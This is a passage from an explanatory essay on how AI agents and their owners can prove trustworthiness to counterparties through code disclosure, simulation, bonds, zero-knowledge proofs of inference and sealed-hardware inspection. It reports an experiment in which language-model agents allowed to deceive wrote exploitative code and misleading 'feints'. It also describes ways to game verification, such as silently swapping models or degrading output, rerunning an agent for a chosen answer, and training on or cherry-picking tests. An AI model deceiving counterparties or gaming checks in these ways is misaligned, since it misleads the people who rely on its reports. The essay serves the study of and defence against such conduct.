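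Each program can also run the other to see what it does. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. Without that small probability, two copies would run each other forever. A program can also look for a mathematical proof that the other one will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that no method can verify the behaviour of every possible program, and proposes that language models read the code instead. Reading the code could work for a payment limit enforced in code, but not for a habit of keeping promises, which depends largely on the model's unreadable weights.

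Even perfectly readable programs can fail to agree. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé imagine two assistants arranging a meeting. The first assistant's owner prefers slot 1, the second's prefers slot 2, and both prefer slot 3 to not meeting. If each owner expects the other's program to give way to one that holds out for its owner's first choice, both submit programs that hold out, and no meeting takes place. They propose a program that checks whether the two default choices clash and, if the other program allows it, switches both to slot 3. Price negotiations carry the same risk because the two sides prefer different deals among those that would suit both.

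### What language models do with open code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read strategies this way. They gave the models the code of 239 human-written programs for the *Iterated* Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84.2% after they scrambled nearly every name.

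These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. But the models only had to answer yes or no, and the programs came from a public library, so nobody had written them to fool a reader. The models were also less accurate on programs that made random choices, as agents built on language models usually do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write their own programs, using the open-weight model Kimi K2. They told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and left a third group free to deceive, including through misleading code. The programs could read each other while they played, and between matches each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Besides the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1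 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent collects one of those coins.

The agents with permission to deceive tried hardest to exploit weaknesses in the other side's code. One of them simulated its opponent's reply to every possible move and picked the move that gave it the best score. These agents were also the only ones to make much use of *feints*, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. GPT-4o labelled the programs, so these counts depend on its judgement. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and lost only a moderate amount to the others. The deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

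In a simulation of evolution, where more successful types became more common, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could become established. So open code doesn't reliably favour honest agents. The experiment gave both sides full access to each other's code, whereas a company that sends its prompt to a supplier usually gets nothing back.

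### When simulating the other side helps or hurts

A supplier with a copy of the purchasing agent could run it to see whether it pays on Friday, without having to understand its code. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out when this makes both sides better off.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and the company share equally. But the company could have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and refuses, so both get nothing. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is a new equilibrium in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, and the company cheats only 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and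 the company gains $25,000.

The company cheats more often as the price of simulation rises. It cheats 7% of the time at $7,000 and would cheat 1% of the time at $1,000. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive to be useful. Alice simulates equally often at any price between zero and $20,000, because she needs to check just often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Simulation can also ruin a deal that would otherwise have worked. In another example, two people could start a business worth 100 points to each. One would protect their shared profits with a four-letter password. The other would be foolish to guess it, since a wrong guess means jail. But if the other partner could easily simulate the password-holder, they could learn the password and steal the money. The password-holder foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both would prefer simulation to be too difficult to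 use.

The hardware deal contains both situations. Simulation would help the supplier learn whether the company pays, which makes the deal possible. But the supplier could also offer the copy $19,900, then $20,000, then $20,100, and find the ceiling without reading the prompt. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a purely competitive game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the side doing the simulating. Haggling over the price is close to such a game. Moving the ceiling into a separate program protects it only if the supplier can't query that program without limit.

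The helpful result also depends on the simulation predicting exactly what the agent will do. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so running a copy shows only how likely each choice is. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Game Theory with Simulation* that this weaker kind of simulation may no longer benefit both sides in a game like Alice's. It can help if the person simulating can choose how much to trust, as a supplier could by holding only part of the stock. The 2023 paper lists other weaknesses. The owner might supply a fake copy or change the agent afterwards, and an agent that can tell a simulation from a real deal could behave well only in the simulation.

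### Disclosing only to a program that has committed itself

The war example has a solution if each country can see what the other has bound itself to do. Country 2 would admit inspectors only if Country 1 had committed itself to a fair division and to not exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this *conditional disclosure*. Each side submits a program that examines the other side's program, then decides how to act and whether to reveal its own side's secret.

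For the hardware deal, the company's program could be "if the supplier's program will reveal its lowest price and split the difference, reveal the ceiling; otherwise, reveal nothing". If the supplier submits a matching program, both programs reveal their limits and the price is $17,000. A supplier that submits a greedier program never learns the ceiling. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can achieve any efficient outcome, provided each player does at least as well as it would if the others were punishing it. Ordinary disclosure can't guarantee this, because whoever discloses first has no protection.

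Programs that require an exact match would be as fragile here as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's method. Their program usually checks what the other program would do, but occasionally cooperates without checking to avoid an endless loop. A cheat can exploit the skipped checks, but if the program skips the check 1% of the time, the cheat can expect to gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

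The theory assumes much more than today's agents can provide. Each side has to show that the code it shared controls its behaviour, but that code may contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an owner can show one without the other. They also suggest letting copies of both agents read each other inside a secure box, which is the idea behind the sealed hardware described later. In 2023 they judged that no human institution or AI system had the transparency and powers of commitment that their scheme needs.

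### Showing part of the agent

James Anton and Dennis Yao studied how inventors could sell ideas without patents. In their 1994 paper, the inventor reveals the whole idea and then asks to be paid for not telling a competitor. Suppose a firm would make $100,000 as the only user of the idea but $30,000 if a rival had it too. Even after hearing the idea, the firm would pay up to $70,000 for the inventor's silence. This threat wouldn't help the purchasing company, which would only hurt itself by telling a second supplier its ceiling.

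Their 2002 paper is more useful here. In it, the inventor gives away part of the idea to show that the rest is worth buying. The company could similarly disclose a sample of its agent's past promises, with the prices removed, and keep everything else private. But if the company picks the sample, it can include only promises the agent kept.

Companies can also be selective about test results. If an agent has an even chance of passing a test of its honesty, a company that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only the results they like. If the audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments are possible, and the experimenter would be tempted to pick results, the experimenter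 does worse than if they could run only the one. An honest company therefore has a reason to give up the option of private retests, or at least to let the supplier see how many it ran.

The supplier should choose which past promises to check. Suppose the company lists 200 promises, of which the agent broke 20. If the supplier picks 20 at random, there is about an 11% chance that it sees no broken ones. If it picks 40, the chance is below 1%, so the company needs to reveal only a fifth of the records, provided the list is complete.

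### Posting a bond

The company could also show nothing and promise to pay if its agent breaks its word. A *bond* is money that the owner forfeits if it betrays the counterparty. Let *G* be what the owner would gain from a betrayal, *d* the probability that someone detects and proves it, and *B* the size of the bond. The bond removes the temptation when

> **d × B ≥ G**

Suppose that on Thursday the company finds the same hardware for $1,500 less elsewhere. The supplier will certainly notice if the company doesn't pay on Friday, but might fail to prove that the agent made a promise, so let *d* be 90%. A bond of about $1,670 is enough. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up even $2,000 for a week costs less than $4, whereas showing the prompt with the ceiling still in it had an expected cost of $1,790.

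That bond might not fully protect the supplier. If turning away other buyers would cost the supplier $2,500, it will want a bond of at least that much, whatever the company stands to gain. Compensation matters because agents also break promises by mistake, and a bond doesn't deter a confused agent. It does give the owner a reason to test the agent and fix it.

Grossman's 1981 paper also covers this case. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can easily see that it has broken down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace information about quality. In Grossman's model, a seller who offers less than full cover arouses suspicion, so good and bad sellers alike offer full cover. The buyer never learns how good the product is, but doesn't need to. Similarly, with a $2,000 bond, the owner of an agent that breaks 1% of its promises expects to lose $20 a deal, and the owner of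 one that breaks 20% expects to lose $400. Both might well post the bond, so the supplier learns little about the agent, but it collects the bond if the deal fails.

Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. A dishonest supplier could deliver late, provoke the company into withholding payment, and then claim the bond. A neutral party may have to hold the money and settle disputes, but they need to see only the contract and payment records, not the agent.

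Bonds work badly when betrayal is hard to detect. Suppose the company shows the supplier its ceiling and asks for a bond against misuse. The supplier could gain $2,900 by pushing the price up to $19,900, and the company might have a 10% chance of proving that this wasn't just hard bargaining. To deter this, the bond would have to be $29,000, more than the hardware costs.

### Contracts, patents and repeat business

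A non-disclosure agreement works like a bond that nobody pays in advance. *B* is the damages a court would award, and *d* is the chance that the owner notices the breach, sues and wins. The agreement deters copying better than exploitation. If a rival would save $50,000 by stealing the agent's code and *d* is 50%, damages of $100,000 would be enough to deter it.

Patents don't solve the problem either. As Schlegel and Sun point out, an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, which helps competitors design around it. Keeping it as a trade secret avoids this but makes it harder to work with others. They add that compliance is hard to ensure even with non-disclosure agreements designed for AI negotiators. Catching misuse afterwards would be less important if agents forgot what they saw when no deal followed, an approach covered in a later section.

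Repeat business can do the work of a bond without anyone putting up money. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers expect future prices to exceed their costs, and keep quality high so as not to lose those profits. If *F* is the value of the future business that the company would lose by being caught, the condition becomes

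> **d × (B + F) ≥ G**

Suppose each deal with the supplier is worth $3,000 to the company, and after each one there is an 80% chance of another. The company can then expect four more deals, worth $12,000, which is much more than the $1,500 it would save by backing out, so it needs no bond. A company that is closing down, or buying from this supplier only once, has no such incentive to keep its word unless other suppliers would hear that it backed out.

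A good track record is also evidence about how the agent behaves, but this evidence goes out of date when the owner changes the agent. If the company's provider replaces the model, a different agent kept last year's 200 promises. The incentive to protect future business remains, because it belongs to the company rather than the agent. A new company has no record, so it will depend more on bonds.

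### When self-disclosure is enough

Some owners would lose little by disclosing how their agent works, because their business depends mainly on other things. A courier firm might use an agent to book collections, but its business depends on its vans, drivers and customers. A rival that copied the agent would gain little beyond saving some programming. Such a firm can show the agent's code and prompt to anyone who asks, as long as neither contains passwords or customers' details.

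Other owners can disclose because the counterparty can't exploit what it sees. An agent that grants refunds under a published policy has no secret limit to discover. If separate software enforces the policy, a customer who reads the whole prompt still can't get more than the policy allows. Owners can often make a prompt safe to disclose by moving secrets out of it and testing the agent against an attacker who has read it.

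Where disclosure could still do harm, the counterparty may be able to cover it by posting a bond, if misuse is easy to detect. A software firm could let a customer examine its agent's code in return for a deposit that the customer loses if copies appear elsewhere. The deposit has to reflect the firm's loss as well as the customer's gain, because a leak may cost the firm far more than it earns the customer.

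## Prove the claim cryptographically and reveal nothing else

A bond compensates the supplier if the purchasing agent breaks a commitment, but the supplier learns little about the agent from it. A company can offer evidence and still keep its secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes one exact statement about a secret and reveals nothing else. For AI models, much of the work on these proofs aims to show that a particular answer came from a particular model.

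At present, customers usually have to trust that an answer came from the advertised model. *NanoZK* (2026), a design for such proofs, points out that a provider could swap in a cheaper model, or return an answer that the advertised calculation didn't produce, and that only contracts deter it. Moonshot's customers couldn't tell that Claude had written answers they received under Kimi's name. If Moonshot had owed them a proof with every answer, it couldn't have provided one for those answers, because Kimi's weights would almost never produce Claude's exact words.

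### How a proof of inference works

*Inference* means running a trained model to get an answer. To prove which model it ran, a provider goes through four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, along with the model's architecture (the layout of its layers).
2. A customer sends a request, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The provider goes back over the calculation and produces a proof that the committed weights lead from that request to that answer.
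4. The customer runs a checking program on the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof.

The weights stay private throughout. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the last step roughly like this:

> **Verify(A, x, y, C, π) → accept or reject**

A is the architecture, x the request, y the answer, C the commitment and π the proof. The program should accept π only if some set of weights matches C and makes A produce y from x.

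Checking a calculation can be far quicker than repeating it. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiply to give a third. Repeating the multiplication the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. Instead, the customer could pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, multiply it by the second table and then by the first, and compare the result with the third table times the same column. That takes three million multiplications, and a wrong table would almost certainly fail the check.

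Proof systems build on tricks of this kind. The provider has to commit to its intermediate results before it learns which random numbers the check will use, so it can't arrange for its errors to cancel out. It also masks those results so the customer can check them without learning the weights. The random numbers usually come from a fingerprint of the provider's commitments, so the customer doesn't have to take part while the provider builds the proof.

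As Gong and colleagues explain, the proof shows only that the answer came from the committed weights, whatever those are. It doesn't show that those weights belong to a model the customer has heard of, or that running them took as much computing as the model's advertised size suggests. Someone still has to confirm that the commitment belongs to version X.

### What FlashProve can prove

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to tell whether a routing service has substituted another model or an attacker has tampered with the answer. FlashProve produces a *zkSNARK*, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the provider. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model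 really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which means that for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it uses only some of its specialised parts, called experts, containing about 17 billion parameters. FlashProve proves only the calculations that took place. It also checks that the model picked the right experts, without revealing which ones.

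*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives most of the following results, which were obtained on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The times for one proof and for a batch come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which then covers roughly 16 million requests |
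| Proving one request by itself | About 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

Anthropic rounds the last of these to 70 to 95 times. The comparison is with *prefill*, the stage where a model reads a prompt. Models read many tokens at once but write them one by one, so writing takes more GPU time per token. The multiple may therefore be lower for whole responses, although the comparison also used a different number format for the ordinary model.

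The figure of 110 tokens a second counts all 1,024 tokens in each test request. In the main test, however, each proof confirmed only the first token of output, so someone could have altered the rest of the reply without affecting the proof. Anthropic also tested proofs that covered every token of the reply, and these took no measurably longer. Counting only the reply tokens, the speed was about 39 a second. A customer should insist on proofs that cover the whole reply.

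The 1,024-token limit, about 750 words of English, covers the prompt and reply together. A purchasing agent's instructions, list of tools and earlier messages could easily exceed it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token limit in August 2026 and described its results as alpha.

FlashProve's main test also assumed that the model always writes its highest-scoring token. Many services instead choose at random among the likely ones. A provider can still prove a random choice if it fixes the *seed*, the number that determines every later choice, in advance. A company that could pick the seed afterwards could rerun its agent until it produced the answer the supplier wanted to hear, then prove that the real model had produced it.

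Ordinary rounding causes another difficulty. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a way to check inference despite random variation, cites an experiment that sent the same request to the model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times. The model picked its highest-scoring token every time, yet it gave 80 different outputs. Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the hardware, the software and the number of requests that run together. FlashProve avoids it by converting the weights to a whole-number version. The provider would have to serve that version to customers too, because an honest answer from the usual version might fail a check based on the whole-number one.

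FlashProve returns the answer first and proves it later on separate hardware. The supplier in the hardware deal can wait four minutes for the proof before setting the stock aside. But if someone runs an agent's code immediately, a tampered answer may do damage before the proof fails.

Customers also have to trust the checking program. Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Anthropic's researchers wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. They supply a slow checker in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs has no such guarantee. A bug there shouldn't let a false claim past a sound checker,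 but it could leak the weights, which is a risk for the owner.

### How quickly proofs have improved

A few years ago, proving the output of a model this large was infeasible. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), producing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but the gap has narrowed over the past two years. The earlier systems Gong and colleagues cite include zkGPT, which proved an answer from the small model GPT-2 in about 25 seconds, and zkLLM, which took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name whose proofs cover all the tokens in a response.

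The only earlier proof for Maverick came from an open-source system called VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to generate a proof for 1,000 tokens and another 17.7 hours to check it. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine, a DGX Spark, so the difference in time exaggerates FlashProve's advantage. The difference in proof size doesn't depend on the machine. Few customers would download VerInf's 93.6 GB proof to check a page of text, but they could download FlashProve's, which is 19 MB, about 5,000 times smaller.

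### Spot-checking instead of proving everything

Few services could afford to prove every response, but a customer can ask for proofs of a random sample. Assume that proving a whole response costs 80 times as much as generating it. If a provider has given 10,000 responses, proving 100 of them costs as much as generating another 8,000, so it adds 80% to the bill. Suppose the provider used a different model for a fraction *s* of the responses and the customer checks *n*. The chance that at least one check exposes the swap is

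> **1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

For a provider that swaps 5% of responses, 100 checks give 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Rarer swaps are harder to catch:

| Responses proved, of 10,000 | Added to the bill | Chance of catching 5% swapped | 1% swapped | One response swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 72% | 22% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 80% | 99.4% | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 240% | Over 99.99% | 95% | 3% |

The total number of responses doesn't appear in the formula, so spot checks suit large services best. If the provider had given a million responses, the same 100 proofs would add only 0.8% to the bill and still catch a 5% swap 99.4% of the time.

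The saving from cheating also grows with volume. Suppose each response costs a cent. The 100 proofs then cost $80, but a provider that used a free model for 5% of 10,000 responses would save only $5. Unless wrong answers do real harm, the check costs far more than the fraud. With a million responses, the fraud could save $500 and the check would still cost $80.

These odds hold only if the customer chooses the sample after the provider has fixed its answers. Otherwise the provider could use the right model just for the responses it expected to prove. The provider should first publish a commitment to the whole list of requests and responses, and the customer should then pick responses at random. A refusal to prove a response must count as a failed check, or the provider would refuse whenever it had cheated.

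A random sample is nearly useless when one response matters much more than the others. The supplier in the hardware deal cares only about the message that promises payment on Friday, and should ask for a proof of that one. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the 58 seconds FlashProve needs for one proof cost about five cents. The obstacle to relying on a proof is how little the supplier would learn from it, not the price of the computing.

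Zero-knowledge proofs are also unnecessary when the weights are public. The customer, or anyone the customer hires, can rerun the model and compare the answers. *DiFR* makes this practical by having both sides use the same seed, so honest answers almost match.

### Why identity is not trustworthiness

A company could train a model to break its promises, commit cryptographically to the model's weights, and then produce valid proofs that every promise came from that model. Proving which model made a promise helps the supplier only if the supplier already has some reason to trust that model, such as a good record under the same version or a favorable verdict from an inspector who tested it.

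The company can prove a little more than the model's identity. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a private model achieved the score its developer claims on a published test. The company could prove that the committed weights scored 95% on a test of promise-keeping, and then that the same weights wrote Friday's promise. It couldn't invent the score or swap the model afterwards, but it could still train the model on the test, or try twenty models and commit to the one that happened to score best.

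A commitment to the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the agent. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a warning that Anthropic published with its model Fable. If a classifier on top of the model detected someone using it to develop frontier language models, Fable's performance would silently get worse. A proof of inference would expose this if the provider switched to other weights. But if the provider instead added hidden instructions to the request, a proof that allowed for a secret system prompt could still pass.

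The purchasing agent needs a proof that keeps its prompt private. Anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the model's input, which here includes the prompt with the price ceiling. The company would have to commit to the prompt as well as the weights, then prove that the committed weights, given the committed prompt and the supplier's latest message, produced the reply. Nothing in principle rules this out. The supplier would then know that the promise came from this model with this prompt, but not what the prompt contained, though the harness could still fail to send the payment.

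Finally, a proof that something happened doesn't show that nothing else happened. 孙 reports an example from Anthropic's announcement: a firm could prove that its chips ran certain inference tasks, but this wouldn't rule out that it was also training another model. Similarly, a list of promises proved to have been kept could leave out the broken ones.

Anthropic also suggests proving how much effort a model spent on a task. Before releasing new code, for example, a developer could prove that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws and reported none. At 39 reply tokens a second, that proof would take one H100 about seven hours. The model may still have missed a flaw, so readers of the proof would need to know how good the model is at finding them. Because each attempt is limited to 1,024 tokens, the million tokens would also have to be split across about a thousand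 attempts or more, which is a poor way to search a large program.

### The forklift and the elephant

Someone who relies on proofs learns only what they think to ask. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which proposes instead that programs bargain inside sealed hardware, gives an example in an appendix. A buyer wants a forklift, and the seller proves that the hidden item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. The buyer pays and receives an elephant. Everything the seller proved was true, but the buyer never thought to ask whether the item needed 40 gallons of water a day or reacted badly to emotional neglect.

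To avoid this, the buyer has to ask a long series of questions, each of which needs another burdensome proof. A buyer who could see the item would know at once which questions were worth asking. The supplier faces a similar risk. Even if the company proves that its agent never withdraws a promise to buy, the agent might still dispute the condition of every delivery, or read a "Friday" deadline as midnight in another time zone.

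The objection is weaker for suppliers than for buyers, because a supplier isn't buying the agent and needs to know about only one transaction, whereas the owner of a forklift is affected by all of its properties. Suppliers can also agree on a standard list of checks and add to it each time an agent surprises one of them, so no single supplier has to think of every problem. After a few hundred deals, the list would cover most of the common problems, and a bond can cover those it misses.

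A supplier or a bank can also ask for a machine-checked proof, which can cover every possible input rather than only the cases someone tested. For example, the company could state in Lean that no sequence of requests makes the payment software approve more than the purchasing agent's limit of $100,000 in a day, and supply a proof for the bank's computer to check. If the code is secret, the company could in principle show in zero knowledge that it holds a valid proof about the code it committed to.

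Even if an agent provably obeys a rule, the rule's wording can leave a loophole. Under a limit of $100,000 a day, an agent can spend $100,000 at 11.59 p.m. and another $100,000 at 12.01 a.m. The bank should have asked for a limit over any 24 hours. Such proofs can also be hard to obtain. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a formal description of a program can be correct and still make it very difficult to prove anything. The company should therefore keep the payment code short, separate it from the rest of the agent, and write it with the proof in mind.

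Stephenson and colleagues also object that the proved claim can itself be valuable information. During the Manhattan Project, confirming that a controlled chain reaction worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. A zero-knowledge proof would have hidden the method, but rivals would still have gained a great deal from knowing the result.

How much a proof about a purchasing agent reveals to suppliers depends on the statement being proved. A proof that the agent's promises are binding gives them almost nothing to exploit, since every company says that about its agent. But a proof that the agent has never paid more than 90% of the list price would be very useful to them in bargaining. Enough proofs that look harmless individually can also reveal something harmful together, just as a series of test offers would reveal the agent's price ceiling. Stephenson and colleagues doubt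 that anyone could prove every relevant property of an invention without giving the invention away. The company should decide which statements it is willing to prove before negotiations begin, and refuse to add more on request.

### Checking code that stays encrypted

The supplier might prefer to run its own test on the agent. *Fully homomorphic encryption* makes this possible without revealing the agent. It lets someone run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything.

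The company encrypts its agent's source code and sends it to the supplier. The supplier has written a program that checks from source code whether an agent is trustworthy and outputs "yes" or "no", signed with the supplier's secret key. The supplier runs this program on the encrypted code and sends back the result, which only the company can decrypt. The company decrypts it, checks that it contains nothing but a signed "yes" or "no", and returns the signed answer. The supplier recognises its own signature, so it knows the company didn't make up the answer.

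The company sees the answer it sends back but not the question, so it could reveal something it meant to keep private. Instead of testing whether the agent is trustworthy, the supplier could run a program that tests whether the agent gives in to threats, or whether its ceiling is above a certain price. The result would still be a signed "yes" or "no", and the company would return it.

A single yes-or-no answer can be worth a lot to a supplier. Suppose the supplier will accept $14,000 or more, considers every ceiling from $15,000 to $25,000 equally likely, and will make one final offer. Its best offer is $19,500, for an average profit of $3,025. If it first learns whether the ceiling is above $21,333, it can ask for $21,333 after a "yes" and $17,667 after a "no". This raises its average profit to about $4,033, so the answer is worth roughly $1,000.

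The supplier might also try to get several answers from one exchange. Once it knows that the first answer was "yes", it could run other questions on the encrypted code and check whether the encrypted results match the first. Good encryption prevents this by mixing in fresh random numbers, so that two encrypted copies of "yes" look different. This randomness does not stop the supplier from replacing the original question with another.

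To fix this, both sides could agree publicly on the checking program, but the supplier would also have to prove that it ran that program. Otherwise, the supplier could run a different one, and the company would have no way to tell.

Swapping the roles is simpler. The company runs the agreed program on its own code, then gives the supplier a zero-knowledge proof that the program returned "yes" for the code the company committed to. The supplier can't substitute a different question because it no longer runs the program, and the company can't falsify the answer. The company can read the program beforehand and refuse to run it if it tests for the ceiling. This repairs the flaw without the encrypted calculation.

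But the supplier's test is now public, so the company can adjust its agent to pass. If the supplier wants to keep the test secret, the original problem returns. Stephenson and colleagues also consider *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. The company could put in its agent and the supplier could put in its test. But the supplier could still choose a test that offers the agent $19,900 and reports whether it accepts, and the company can't know that a secret test is harmless. Someone else would have to read both the test and the agent.

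Cryptographic proof also assumes that someone can write the checking program. That is realistic for a spending limit enforced in code, but nobody knows how to write a program that reads an agent's code and weights and decides whether the agent is trustworthy. Even a perfect check of the committed code wouldn't show that the agent later runs that same code. Sealed hardware is needed for that.

### When a proof is enough

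Cryptographic proof works well for identity claims and rule claims, provided that someone can supply what the proof leaves out.

| Claim | What the company can prove | What the counterparty still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Version X wrote this promise | The committed weights produced it | Confirmation that the commitment is to version X |
| The agent can't spend over $100,000 a day | The committed payment code never approves more | Evidence that this code controls the account |
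| The agent keeps its word | A score on an agreed test | Evidence about situations outside the test |

The bank in the second row can meet the need itself by refusing any payment that the committed code hasn't approved. The supplier in the third row has no such remedy and would do better to ask for binding purchase orders.

A proof also has to cost less than the alternatives. Computing one costs a few cents, far less than the $1,790 expected cost of showing the whole prompt with the ceiling still in it. But once the company has moved the ceiling out, showing the rest costs only about $50, which is less than the cost of building a proof system. A company with one supplier should just show the prompt. A company with thousands of suppliers, or a provider whose weights are worth billions, can spread the engineering cost over many proofs.

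## Let programs inspect the agent inside sealed hardware

A program can read both the supplier's secret test and the company's agent, so no person has to know both secrets. If the program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), neither side can watch it work, and afterwards the hardware can delete everything except the verdict.

### How a sealed inspection works

For the hardware deal, the inspection could go as follows:

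1. The company and the supplier agree on an inspecting program and on what it may release, such as a "yes" or "no" on whether the agent honours its deals.
2. A cloud provider starts the program inside a TEE.
3. Both sides ask the TEE for an attestation and check that it is running the agreed program.
4. The company sends in its agent and the supplier sends in its tests, both over encrypted connections.
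5. The program reads the prompt and the tests, throws out any test that asks about the ceiling, runs the rest on the agent, and releases the verdict.
6. The TEE shuts down and destroys the key to its memory, so nobody can recover what the program saw.

The whole scheme depends on the third step. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip computes a fingerprint of the code it loads, called a *measurement*, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed report also includes a random number from whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

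A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which code produces it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing the source code and compiling it so that the result is always the same. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare fingerprints.

The inspecting program can itself be a language model, so nobody has to define "keeps its word" exactly, as they would for a zero-knowledge proof. The program can read the agent's prompt and logs, detect oddities and choose further tests based on them. It can also detect important facts that a true description omits. If a seller described an elephant only as a good lifter, the program would identify it as an elephant.

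### Selling an invention inside a TEE

Stephenson and colleagues analysed a harder case, in which an inventor wants to sell an idea to an investor. The idea is worth ω with the investor's help, but the inventor alone could make only a fraction of that, α₀ω. Without a TEE, the investor can use whatever the inventor describes and pay nothing. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and makes α₀ω, and the investor makes nothing. If the idea is worth $1 million with investment and $400,000 without, together they miss out on $600,000.

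With a TEE, the sale has five steps:

1. The inventor learns what the idea is worth, and nobody else does.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into the TEE. If either refuses, there is no sale.
3. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor decides how much of the idea to give to the other agent.
4. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent reveals the idea, the agents bargain over the price, and each one accepts or leaves.
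5. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same moment. If either leaves, it deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. For the inventor this comes to α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω), so the price is

> **P = ω × (1 + α₀) / 2**

In the example α₀ is 0.4, so the inventor gets 70% of the value, or $700,000, and the investor keeps $300,000. Both do better than they would without the TEE. The more the agent reveals, the more the investor pays the inventor, and the investor can't use what was revealed without paying. So revealing everything is rational, as long as the secret isn't worth more than the hardware can protect.

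Deals can still work when the agents misprice ideas. Suppose ideas are worth anything from 0 to 1, the inventor's share is 60%, and the investor's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much. The inventor's agent rejects every low offer, so half the deals fail. The investor still profits on average if the errors are no larger than 0.4. If the investor caps its agent's budget at 0.6, the right price for the best possible idea, the tolerable error rises to 0.6.

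### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

The providers that run the TEEs might try to steal the secret. To make this harder, the owner can split it into encrypted shares and give each share to a different provider, so that any *k* providers can rebuild the secret but fewer can't. Stephenson and colleagues ask when *k* providers would profit from colluding.

Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a breach at one provider. For a group of *k*, they take the chance of detection to be

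> **p_k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ)**

If γ (gamma) is 1, each provider's breach comes to light independently of the others. A larger γ means that conspiracies are easier to spot than that, perhaps because more people could talk. If the group escapes detection, each member gains ω/*k*. If not, each loses a penalty *C*. Collusion doesn't pay when

> **(1 − p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C**

Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

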